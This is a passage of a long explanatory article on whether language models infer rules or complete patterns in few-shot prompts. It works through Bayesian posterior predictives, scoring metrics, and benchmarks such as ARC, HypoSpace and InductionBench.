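# Testing whether language models infer rules or complete patterns: in-context learning and the missing reference distribution

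## Learning a rule from examples in a prompt

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. A user who wants film reviews sorted into positive and negative can write four reviews with their labels, add a fifth without one, and let the model supply the fifth label. Researchers call this a "few-shot" prompt, where each labeled example is a shot.

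Language models work by next-token prediction. Given a stretch of text, a model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce a longer answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights on a very large body of text until the probabilities favour the tokens that actually follow. A Stanford AI Lab post describes a puzzling mismatch between pretraining, which teaches a model to continue ordinary text, and the model's ability to learn from a list of examples, which nobody trained it to do.

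*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a three-line prompt. The first line states that Albert Einstein was German, the second states that Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and the third stops after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, assigns the highest probability to "Polish". The model may have inferred from the first two lines that a nationality follows each name, or "Polish" may follow Marie Curie's name so often in the training text that those lines hardly mattered.

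### Two explanations of a correct answer

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) call the two candidates algorithmic inference and pattern completion. Algorithmic inference means using the examples to weigh the rules that could have produced them, then predicting from the rules that remain. Pattern completion means predicting from surface regularities or remembered tasks without weighing rules. Ozelim and Zenil illustrate pattern completion with two deliberately crude predictors. One ignores the new input and assigns each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the examples so far. The other finds the example whose input looks most like the new input and copies its output.

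Rule inference and pattern completion predict the same answer on a familiar task, so a high score there does little to distinguish them. Their predictions differ when the task is new or when a surface regularity points to the wrong answer. A model that infers rules should handle an unfamiliar task if the examples identify the rule, and should improve as more examples rule out alternatives. A model that completes patterns should instead give the most common output, copy the output of the most similar example, or perform the familiar task that the new one resembles.

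Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) built misleading prompts in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. One shows three sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60 as the test question. Counting upward gives 4, while subtracting gives 8. In another, every worked equation has the answer 83, but the test equation has the answer 16. In a third, all the labels are swapped, so praise is labeled "negative" and a model must go against the usual meaning of the words to follow the examples.

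Wen and colleagues ran these tests on successive snapshots of open models saved during pretraining. On the counting test, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten common datasets stayed steady throughout pretraining, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal these reversals in how the model treated the prompt. A single explanation may not fit a given model, since the same network switched between the two behaviours within a short stretch of training. A snapshot's behaviour on one dataset was also usually a poor predictor of its behaviour on another.

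A different design makes the task unfamiliar. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) distinguish task retrieval, which is recalling a task met in pretraining, from task learning, which is learning a new mapping from the prompt. They replaced some of the words in each input with unrelated words. In one version the replacement was consistent, so that "school" always became "apple" and a reader could in principle recover the original. In the other version each occurrence got a new random substitute, so there was no code to learn. The unchanged words can still help a model recognize a known task, but they help equally in both versions, so the difference in accuracy isolates what the model gained from a learnable code.

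The models were usually slightly more accurate under the consistent code than under the random one. With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly with the consistent code and 64.7% with the random one. Across four models and four datasets, the gap ranged from slightly below zero to 9.5 points and was positive in 13 of the 16 cases. So the models did learn something from the prompt. But they also scored well above chance on several datasets when there was no code to learn, so a good part of their accuracy came from something other than learning the code.

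Tests like these depend on a judgement about which rule is more plausible. In the counting prompt, the rule "each answer is one more than the last" also fits all three examples. A person rejects it because it would make the sums pointless, but that reason comes from a belief about how such prompts are produced, not from the examples. Calling 4 a failure of inference therefore assumes that the subtraction rule deserved more weight, and how much more is a question of probability.

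### What three numbers leave open

The sequence 2, 4, 8 fits at least two rules exactly. If each number is double the one before, the next is 16. If the nth number is n² − n + 2, the next is 14. MathWorld's *Plane Division by Circles* explains that this formula gives the largest number of regions into which n circles can divide a plane, so it was not invented to fit these three numbers. The numbers alone are not enough to choose between the two rules, and the same problem arises with any finite set of examples, because more than one rule will always fit.

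The prior is the weight a predictor gives each rule, based on its plausibility, before seeing any examples. A predictor might, for illustration, consider three rules and give a weight of 0.60 to doubling, 0.25 to adding two, and 0.15 to the circle formula.

| Rule | Sequence | Prior | Weight after 2, 4 | Weight after 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Adding two | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
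| n² − n + 2 | 2, 4, 8, 14 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The numbers 2 and 4 fit all three rules, so the weights do not move. The 8 eliminates adding two. The two survivors keep their ratio of four to one, and dividing each by their total of 0.75 makes the weights sum to one again. These updated weights are the posterior. The prediction for the next number follows by letting each surviving rule vote with its weight: 16 with probability 0.80 and 14 with probability 0.20. This set of probabilities for the next answer is the posterior predictive. In general form,

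P(next answer | examples) = sum over rules of P(next answer | rule) × P(rule | examples),

where P(rule | examples) is proportional to the prior of the rule times the probability of the examples under it. That last step is Bayes' rule. If the next number turns out to be 14, doubling drops out and the prediction for the fifth number is 22 with certainty.

In this example a rule either fits or fails, but often the fit comes in degrees. In the number game, a classic psychology task, people see a few numbers from a hidden set and judge which others belong to it. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) reports that people who have seen only 16 rate 64 as about 50% likely to belong. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they are nearly certain that powers of two belong, still think an even number such as 24 might, and almost rule out 23.

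Bayes' rule produces the same pattern. If the numbers run from 1 to 100 and the examples are random draws from the hidden set, there are seven powers of two and fifty even numbers. A single draw of 16 is therefore about seven times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers", and four such draws are about 2,600 times as probable. "Even numbers" remains possible but becomes less likely with each such draw.

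The game also doesn't cleanly separate rules from surface similarity. People sometimes generalise by closeness, judging that 11 fits better with 10 than 15 does, and *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Bayesian model whose prior includes both rule-based and similarity-based concepts. An answer that tracks similarity can therefore come from sound inference, if "numbers near 10" was among the hypotheses. Pattern completion involves no weighing of hypotheses, but a single answer seldom shows whether any weighing took place.

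### Where the comparison with Bayes' rule comes from

Xie and colleagues first proposed that language models do something like this on their own. In their account, a hidden concept generates each training document, such as a biography format in which a name is followed by a nationality and then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to estimate which concept generated the document it is reading. When given a prompt, the model likewise estimates the concept that the examples share. Its output is then a posterior predictive distribution over concepts, which makes in-context learning a form of implicit Bayesian inference.

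The proof by Xie and colleagues depends on how quickly wrong concepts lose weight. If each example is on average half as probable under a rival concept as under the true one, ten examples cut the rival's relative weight by a factor of about a thousand. But prompts do not look like training documents. Biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and these abrupt transitions add noise to the estimate. Xie and colleagues showed that the prediction still converges on the best answer when the information in each example outweighs that noise. They also found in-context learning in small networks they trained on artificial text with hidden concepts.

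The result assumes that the model reproduces its training distribution exactly and that the concept behind the prompt belongs to the family of concepts that generated the training text. Under the second assumption, the model identifies a task it has already learned. This counts as inference because the model compares hypotheses, but the result does not cover wholly new tasks, where inference would be easiest to distinguish from recall.

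The evidence on this point is mixed. The Stanford AI Lab post recounts an experiment by Min and colleagues on 12 models, in which random labels in the examples barely lowered accuracy, while replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by up to 16 percentage points. On the Bayesian reading, the format, topic and set of labels were enough to locate a known task. The results would be the same if familiar cues had triggered recall of a task. But the post also describes an artificial task that maps sports to animals and vegetables to sports. GPT-3 learned it almost perfectly, and the labels in the examples mattered a good deal. The post suggests that a model may combine familiar operations, such as swapping labels, to perform a task it has never seen.

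Later theoretical work measures models against the Bayesian predictor. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split a model's expected squared error into two parts. The posterior variance is the error that even the Bayesian predictor makes, because the examples leave some uncertainty. The Bayes gap is the additional error from failing to match that predictor. Their bounds on the gap hold for a simplified network that gives every example equal weight and is trained and tested on the same mixture of tasks. The theorem is therefore narrower than the title suggests and does not cover models trained on web text. The split is still useful for distinguishing a model's own errors from those that the limited evidence makes unavoidable.

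### Scoring a prediction

A model can be compared with a posterior predictive by log-loss, a penalty in bits equal to −log₂ of the probability a predictor gave to what happened. A posterior predictive that gives 0.80 to 16 and 0.20 to 14 has a penalty of 0.32 bits if 16 comes next and 2.32 bits if 14 does. A more confident predictor that gives 0.99 to 16 has almost no penalty if 16 comes next, but 6.64 bits if 14 does. If sequences that begin 2, 4, 8 follow the two rules in the proportion four to one, the more confident predictor averages 1.34 bits and the posterior predictive averages 0.72. No predictor can do better on average than the posterior predictive when the prior matches the way the tasks arise.

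Log-loss needs an outcome. To compare two sets of probabilities directly, Ozelim and Zenil use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric distance that runs from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. One first averages the two distributions, then measures how far each lies from the average, and takes the mean of the two results:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m), with m = ½(p + q) and KL(p, m) = sum of p × log₂(p/m).

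If p gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5 and q gives the first answer a probability of 1, their average m gives the answers probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence from m is 0.208 bits for p and 0.415 bits for q. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of these two values, about 0.31 bits.

Such a comparison requires a reference distribution, meaning a stated posterior predictive against which to hold the model's own probabilities. The three-rule table is a toy version; Ozelim and Zenil derive theirs from a prior over short computer programs. Three properties of a model are then worth keeping apart:

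- Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the answer key, the single answer per question that a benchmark counts as correct.
- Calibration is agreement between confidence and success, so that answers given with 80% confidence prove right 80% of the time.
- Fidelity is how closely the model's probabilities match the reference distribution.

A model can be accurate, well calibrated or close to the reference distribution without being the other two. If the answer key lists 14, the predictor that assigns 0.80 to 16 gets the question wrong even though its reasoning was faultless. A predictor that ignores every example and reports how often each answer occurs across the whole test is well calibrated but may be far from the reference. The predictor that assigns 0.99 to 16 has the same top answer as the reference, and so the same accuracy, but is 0.08 bits away from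 it.

Fidelity is also ambiguous, because a predictor can differ from the reference in its starting weights without making an error in inference. Someone who began with equal weights on doubling and the circle formula should, after seeing 2, 4, 8, give 16 and 14 equal probability. That prediction follows Bayes' rule exactly but is still 0.07 bits from the reference, nearly as far as the bold predictor's.

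## Benchmarks with one correct answer

Most benchmarks have an answer key but no reference distribution. For rule learning, the best-known example is ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which François Chollet published in 2019. An ARC puzzle usually shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for instance by completing a pattern or removing everything except the largest shape. The solver then gets a new grid and has to produce the output the rule would give.

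CLRS, named after the initials of a standard algorithms textbook's four authors, tests whether a system can carry out known algorithms such as sorting. The algorithm is fixed in advance, so there is little doubt about which output is correct. But insertion sort and quicksort turn the same list into the same sorted list, so a correct output doesn't show which procedure the system followed, or whether it took a shortcut that fails on other lists. Ozelim and Zenil object that ARC and CLRS score a system against the single intended answer rather than against what the evidence supports.

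### The case against an answer key

The objection rests on four premises:

1. More than one rule fits the examples.
2. The key gives credit for only one answer.
3. A model that completes patterns can produce that answer.
4. A model that weighs the rules correctly can produce a different one.

If all four hold, marking an answer right or wrong does not show whether the model inferred the rule.

More than one rule always fits a finite set of examples, but the ambiguity is often harmless. Doubling and the circle formula both fit 2, 4, and both give 8 as the next number. A benchmark has a problem only when two or more rules with appreciable weight fit the examples but give different answers to the test question.

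Benchmark designers can choose to credit more than one answer. ARC, for example, allows two attempts at each test grid. With two attempts at continuing 2, 4, 8, a sound reasoner could give both 16 and 14 and lose no credit. However, the two attempts wouldn't show how much more likely the model considered its first answer than its second. Some other benchmarks list every hypothesis that the evidence allows.

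How easily a model can match the answer key by copying depends on the form of the answer. On a yes-or-no task with balanced labels, a model that always says "yes" is right half the time. Relying on similarity can work much better. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) compared language models with classifiers including nearest neighbours, which gives each new string the label of the most similar strings in its training data. Nearest neighbours reached 87% on spotting the sequence "abcabb" inside longer strings, and 72% on judging whether one part of a string is the reverse of the other. An ARC grid is far harder to match by luck, since it can have 900 cells in ten colours. But a model can still produce the right grid with an unintended rule that agrees with the intended one on that input.

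A sound reasoner is marked wrong whenever the answer key lists the less likely answer, such as 14 after 2, 4, 8. If 16 comes next 80% of the time, the ideal predictor scores 80%, and so does a program that doubles the last number without looking at the others. Errors in the key also lower the score a sound reasoner can expect. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so a model that had learned a task perfectly would score only 95% on average.

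### When enough examples settle the answer

The best reply is that a good benchmark gives enough examples to leave one reasonable answer. Puzzle writers choose examples that rule out the obvious alternatives, and they can check that other people reach the same answer.

Examples help identify the right rule only if its rivals would give different answers on them. Suppose every demonstration in a grid puzzle deletes a red shape that is also the smallest shape. "Delete red" and "delete the smallest" fit equally well, and a hundred more demonstrations of that kind would not distinguish them. One demonstration with a large red shape and a small blue one would. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports a controlled version of this, in which small transformers had to work out which of two modular-arithmetic tasks a prompt contained. Evidence for the right task grew in proportion to the number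 of examples that distinguished the two, and errors fell quickly. The models needed fewer examples when each one revealed more about the task.

Ozelim and Zenil's own figures give the reply considerable support. In their rule-learning tasks, they counted how many candidate answers remained possible after each example. Only one remained in 63% of all cases, and in 93% of cases by the final example. These percentages depend on the finite set of short programs they allowed as rules. A longer program could always fit the same examples and give another answer, so the reply also depends on agreement that such a program deserves almost no weight.

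When only one answer is reasonable, a model that gives another has either misread the evidence or failed to apply the rule. A right answer is much less informative, because a model can also reach it through memory or resemblance.

### What high ARC scores leave open

Recent ARC scores make the problem with right answers more pressing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, and 90.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In the 2026 ARC Prize competition, whose results came out on December 4, Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25% of the ARC-AGI-2 test without internet access, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%, according to Faisal's *ARC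 Prize 2026* (2026).

The competition keeps its test puzzles private, which prevents a system from recalling their answers, but the system can still have practised on many similar puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, but about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. The model may have learned to infer rules of one familiar kind or may have learned a stock of common transformations, and either would explain both scores.

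The Decoder also reports on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzle games. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move to test them. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8. Ning considers this consistent with training on the genre, but a reasoner with a strong prior would also be expected to perform according to how well that prior suited the puzzle.

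Two projects evaluate more than the output grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares the rules that models and people give for puzzles in ConceptARC, a related benchmark, with the abstractions that the designers intended. The models came close to human accuracy and sometimes exceeded it, but accuracy alone could not show whether their rules matched those abstractions. A stated rule can expose an unintended shortcut, though a model may state one rule and use another. *PotARCin* (2026) instead tests whether a model can reuse the rule from an ARC puzzle in closely related applications. Success across several applications makes it less likely that a different rule produced the right answers by chance, but related puzzles can share the same surface cues.

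ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the answer grid with games that have no instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is the square of the human action count divided by the system's, up to a maximum of one. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, and 100% with an adapter that carried its reasoning from one move to the next. This scoring rewards fast learning, which an answer key doesn't measure. But the standard is still a person's performance, which doesn't specify what a player should believe after each move.

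### Changing the labels

Another approach is to keep the answer key but alter the examples in the prompt. If a model has learned from those examples how inputs relate to labels, breaking that relationship should lower its score.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) made this test famous in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, with the random-label experiment mentioned earlier. They tested six models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters. They ran each model in two ways, predicting either the label from the input or the input from the label, and counted these as 12 models. The 26 datasets covered tasks such as sentiment analysis and multiple-choice questions, but they tested the two largest models on only six of them. Each prompt had 16 examples with correct labels, 16 with random labels, or no examples.

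Using random labels in the examples lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, so most of the benefit of having examples remained. Models that predicted the label from the input lost 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the real label set, so the examples helped partly by showing which labels were available.

These results rule out the assumption that a gain from examples must come from learning which label goes with which input. They don't show that the models ignored evidence. Consider a Bayesian reasoner choosing between the usual meaning of two labels and its reverse, where each label has a probability e of being an error. If m examples match the usual meaning and w contradict it, then

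odds for the usual meaning = prior odds × ((1 − e)/e)^(m − w).

With random labels, m and w are equal on average, so the evidence tends to cancel out and the prior determines the answer. The reasoner might also suspect that the labels are random, which would move its confidence towards one half, but its top answer would still be the usual label. Because accuracy counts only the top answer, scoring against an answer key can't distinguish a model that overlooked the random labels from one that noticed them and became unsure.

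Labels that are always wrong make a sharper test because, in a two-label task, they follow a reversed rule. Even at an assumed label error rate of 30%, sixteen reversed labels multiply the odds in favour of the reversed rule by about 770,000. Yet Min and colleagues found that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, kept 97% of the benefit of the examples in multiple choice when every label was wrong. In classification it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no examples. The model either had an extremely strong prior against the reversed rule or made little use of how the examples paired inputs with labels.

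### Recognising a task and learning one

When a model relies on familiar meanings, it is hard to tell whether it could learn a new mapping. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguished task learning from task recognition. In task recognition, a model identifies the task from the inputs and the set of labels, without using how they are paired. Fang and colleagues later called a similar idea task retrieval.

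Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets. The first had correct labels. The second had random labels, so models could rely only on task recognition. The third removed the task instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so that "positive" might become 1 and "negative" 0. They drew a new assignment for every prompt, because models already tend to associate 0 with "negative". They tested GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, Meta's OPT models from 350 million to 66 billion, and Meta's LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion.

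With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and prompts lengthened. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly, while large ones improved steadily with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with correct labels. The largest LLaMA model also improved, but it still did worse with symbols than with correct labels. The small effect that Min and colleagues found was therefore partly due to their choice of models and prompt length, since most of their experiments used models of up to 13 billion parameters.

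In the symbol test, the model can't get the answer from the ordinary meaning of the label. But the categories are still familiar, so a model that can already sort reviews into praise and complaint only has to work out which symbol stands for which. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that large models may map the examples back to concepts from pretraining, which would be an advanced form of task recognition. The gains were also smaller for judging whether one sentence follows from another than for sentiment, which is a simpler task.

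In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) used the same kinds of prompt to track the two abilities through pretraining. Between successive snapshots, accuracy with random labels and accuracy with symbols often moved in opposite directions by more than one point each, in some models more than half the time. They conclude that the abilities compete. However, two scores that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time, so the frequency alone is modest evidence. They also found that models with more intense competition tended to end up worse at in-context learning, with a correlation of −0.59.

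*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports a larger role for labels than Min and colleagues found. Sixteen examples raised accuracy on a counting task from 32.1% to 54.4%. With shuffled labels, the Qwen3-VL models were less accurate than with no examples, and the larger models fell further, so the mere presence of examples did not help in those tests. The drop doesn't show what the models learned from correct labels, because shuffling would also lower the accuracy of a model that copied the label of a similar image.

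*Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026) extends the control to models of proteins, images and time series. It covers 100 tasks with up to 64 examples. It compares correct pairs with mismatched ones, keeping the test question and its correct answer the same, so any systematic difference must come from the pairing.

*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tests whether a model can learn from labelled examples to name a disturbance to its own internal activity. The disturbance was either dropout, which sets some values to zero, or added random noise. Models that could already name the disturbance better than chance also learned when the two labels were swapped, but less well or more slowly than with the correct labels. This is what we would expect if examples shift an existing prior. Learning the swapped labels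 is hard to explain by recall alone, because they contradict what the model already knew. However, accuracy doesn't show how far each example should have shifted the prior.

### Nine artificial tasks

De Wynter tried to remove all familiar content. The study used nine tasks on artificial data, such as binary strings, mazes and sequences of nonsense symbols. Programs generated the data with adjustable probabilities, so that the test inputs could resemble the examples or differ from them by a known amount. De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, collecting 1.89 million predictions from each, with up to 100 examples in the prompt. The study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. De Wynter expected them to do better but to remain brittle.

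| Task | Average of models at best prompt | Best single model | Best simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 96% | 87% |
| Is one part the reverse of the other? | 61% | 77% | 72% |
| Do these stack operations give this result? | 73% | 92% | 72% |
| Is this vending machine balance correct? | 81% | 94% | 84% |
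| Do these moves join two parts of a path? | 77% | 83% | – |
| Do these moves solve the maze? | 63% | 70% | – |
| Does the path visit every point of the graph once? | 89% | 93% | – |
| What is the vending machine balance? | 16% | 20% | – |

The simple classifiers were decision trees, nearest neighbours and a small neural network, and de Wynter reported the best of them for each task. The best classifier beat the language models' average on three of the five tasks where both ran, but the best language model beat it on every task except counting zeros. A high score therefore can't be treated as a sign of a special capacity for inference, since generic methods with no knowledge of the rule came close or did better. The comparison is uneven, though, because the classifiers trained on 2,000 labelled strings and the prompts held at most 100.

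Because the data are artificial, a model is unlikely to remember individual test items, and the deliberate label errors guard against memorised answers. De Wynter also ran some of the tasks on a network with random weights. It produced gibberish and scored zero however many examples the prompt contained, so the examples help only a model that has gained something from pretraining. It remains unclear whether pretraining provides a general ability to infer rules or a store of similar problems.

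The wording of the prompt also affects what a correct answer shows. Some of de Wynter's prompts described the task, and the description for counting zeros states the rule, so a correct answer may show that the model followed an instruction rather than inferred the rule. A "word salad" version replaced the description with random words but kept the examples. Its accuracy started low, at times at zero, and rose quickly with more examples. At its best it averaged 80% for counting zeros and 92% for finding "abcabb", almost the same as with real instructions. De Wynter reports that word salad came within one standard deviation of the best ordinary prompts on seven of the nine tasks, but some of those deviations are wide. On reversal, stack operations and solving mazes, the word-salad averages were 51%, 56% and 54%, close to a coin toss. Examples without a usable instruction therefore seem to have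 been enough for only some of the rules.

Shuffling the order of the examples made little difference. When all the examples had the same label, GPT-4o's accuracy matched or exceeded its usual level. De Wynter takes this as evidence that the balance of labels matters little. But with examples and no description, GPT-4o averaged 48% when the labels were all the same and 47% when they were mixed. A model that always gave the same answer would do as well, so the similar scores are weak evidence about whether GPT-4o learned from the examples when it had no description.

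De Wynter uses a definition from computational learning theory, under which a learner must keep its error low on new inputs from any distribution, including ones unlike the examples. The models did not fully meet this standard. Accuracy fell as the test data moved away from the examples. It fell more than three times as steeply with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for intermediate steps, as with examples alone. The effect varied a good deal between models. Average accuracy also differed by as much as 31 points between tasks that a simple machine with a fixed number of states can solve. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but a fragile one that depends on statistical regularities in the prompt.

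Shifting the distribution can reveal shortcuts that random labels cannot, because a shortcut that works on one kind of input often fails on another. But it does not test inference alone. In the reversal task, the average string grew from 86 to 567 characters as the test data moved away from the examples, so a model that had inferred the rule could still fail to apply it to the longer strings. The zero-counting task avoids this problem because its strings stay at about 17 or 18 characters and only the sequence of digits changes.

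## Benchmarks that list every hypothesis the evidence allows

When several rules fit the examples, a benchmark can list them all instead of choosing one as the answer. This list, the admissible set, contains every hypothesis in a stated family that agrees with the evidence. A model gets credit for any hypothesis in the set, so it doesn't lose marks for a sound answer that a single-answer key would omit.

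The set also shows whether a question has a definite answer. In *Identifiability and Order-Dimension Limits of In-Context Learning on Partial Orders*, Ansari, Dutta and Das (2026) prove that a yes-or-no answer is certain to be right only if every admissible hypothesis gives that answer. They study partial orders, such as the order in which someone has to do a set of tasks. Suppose task A must come before B but need not come before C. Then B need not come before C either, because if it had to, A would also have to come before C. Whether C must come before B remains open, since both answers fit the evidence.

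More examples don't always close such gaps. Four tasks form 12 ordered pairs. Ansari and colleagues went through all 219 possible partial orders of four tasks and found that, even with the answers for 11 pairs, the twelfth remained open about 45% of the time on average. In those cases, a model can match an answer key only by guessing correctly.

### Finding all the explanations

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains three kinds of puzzle, all small enough for a computer to list every hypothesis the evidence allows. In the causal puzzles, the model is told which parts of a network respond when an experimenter disturbs one part, and it proposes arrows between the parts that would explain the responses. In the block puzzles, it is given a top view showing which columns of a grid contain blocks, and it proposes three-dimensional structures in which no block floats. In the genetic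 puzzles, it is told whether parents and offspring have a trait, and it proposes a logical formula that links the two. Limits on the size of the network, the height of the structure and the depth of the formula keep each list finite.

A block puzzle with two occupied columns and a maximum height of three shows how the scoring works. Because blocks can't float, the height of each column describes the whole structure. The admissible set has nine members, written here as (left height, right height):

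(1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (2,1), (2,2), (2,3), (3,1), (3,2), (3,3)

Suppose a model makes nine proposals: (1,1) three times; (2,2) twice; (1,2), (2,1) and (3,3) once each; and one structure with a floating block.

- Validity is the share of proposals that fit the evidence, here 8 of 9, or 89%.
- Uniqueness is the share of proposals that don't repeat an earlier one, whether or not they are valid, here 6 of 9, or 67%.
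- Recovery is the share of the admissible set that the model found, here 5 of 9, or 56%.

Chen and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, usually allowing as many proposals as there were valid hypotheses. The strongest models found nearly all of them in the smaller causal and block puzzles, so Chen and colleagues gave three of these models puzzles with more valid hypotheses. Every proposal for the larger puzzles was valid, but the share of hypotheses the models found fell sharply.

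| Model | Recovery, 27 block structures | Recovery, 125 block structures | Recovery, six-part causal networks | Recovery, 160 causal networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 75.2% | 99.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 64.8% | 99.2% | 72.4% |
| Grok 4 | 99.8% | 79.2% | 99.8% | 57.7% |

An answer key would have missed this decline, since any single proposal was correct. Chen and colleagues attribute it to models that concentrate on a few favourite hypotheses. If a model draws N hypotheses independently, its expected recovery is

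average over the admissible set of 1 − (1 − p)^N,

where p is the probability the model gives to each hypothesis. Hypotheses with a very small p rarely turn up.

But even a model that gave every hypothesis equal probability would usually miss some if it drew them independently. Nine draws from a uniform distribution over the nine block structures find 65% of them on average, and for large sets, with as many draws as hypotheses, the average is about 63%. GPT-5 can do better because it sees its earlier proposals and can avoid repeating them. Recovery therefore depends heavily on how well a model searches and keeps track of a list, so it is a poor guide to the probability the model gives each hypothesis.

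The genetic puzzles were the hardest. At the top level, GPT-5 recovered 48% of the formulas and GPT-4o 14%. None of the seven models found any formulas with four or five operators. Allowing three times as many proposals didn't reliably help, and Gemini's recovery fell by almost 10 points. When Chen and colleagues instead asked for formulas with a specified number of operators, four models found some of the longer ones, and Grok 4 reached 17%.

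Missing the longer formulas is often not a serious failure, because many of them make exactly the same predictions as shorter ones. With two yes-or-no inputs, there are only 16 possible functions. For example, "x or (x and y)" always equals "x", but the simplification rules that Chen and colleagues describe would not merge the two. A model that leaves out the longer version misses a hypothesis on the list, but its predictions are no worse.

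Chen and colleagues also used real data on which yeast cells survive when researchers disable one or two of six genes. GPT-5 and Grok 4 found every Boolean hypothesis that fitted the results. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B found none, although most of their proposals differed from one another.

### The same set with different weights

An admissible set specifies which hypotheses are possible but not how likely each one is. In the two-column puzzle, six of the nine admissible structures have a left column at least two blocks high, so a predictor that weights all nine equally gives this outcome a probability of 67%. Another predictor might give taller structures less weight, halving it for every extra block. Its probabilities for a left column of one, two or three blocks are then 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so it gives the same outcome a probability of 43%. Both predictors allow the same nine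 structures and no others, so HypoSpace provides no basis for preferring one prediction to the other.

Nine independent draws from the second predictor would cover about 55% of the set on average, compared with 65% for the first. Low recovery can therefore reflect a prior rather than a failure of inference. Chen and colleagues found that many models favour simple hypotheses and called this a bias. It would be a bias if all the hypotheses deserved equal weight, but a reasoner with good reason to expect simple explanations would also favour them.

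Training also affects how a model spreads its proposals across hypotheses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) examines reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded answers more likely. The standard objective multiplies each answer's update by the answer's current probability, so an answer that starts slightly ahead pulls further ahead, even if its rivals earn the same reward. Sinha and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each reward by how often the answer occurred.

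Training language models on the HypoSpace puzzles with the corrected objective instead of the uncorrected one raised recovery from 16% to 44% on causal networks, from 32% to 90% on block structures and from 10% to 61% on genetic formulas. Low coverage is therefore partly due to the training objective. The corrected objective trains the model to give hypotheses probabilities proportional to their reward. If all valid hypotheses earn the same reward, the model is trained to weight them equally, which is also a choice of prior.

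### Enough data to identify one function

Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *InductionBench*, avoided the question of weights by supplying enough data to leave only one possible function. Their functions rewrite strings of letters, changing or deleting a letter according to its neighbours. There are three classes:

- In input strictly local functions, the change depends on the preceding letters of the input.
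- In left output strictly local functions, it depends on the preceding letters of the output.
- In right output strictly local functions, it depends on the following letters of the output.

The window size, k, counts the letter itself and the neighbours that can affect it. For an input strictly local function, the outputs for all strings of up to k letters are enough to identify the function. With the letters a and b and a window of two, six examples are enough:

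| Input | a | b | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | a | b | aa | ab | bb | bb |

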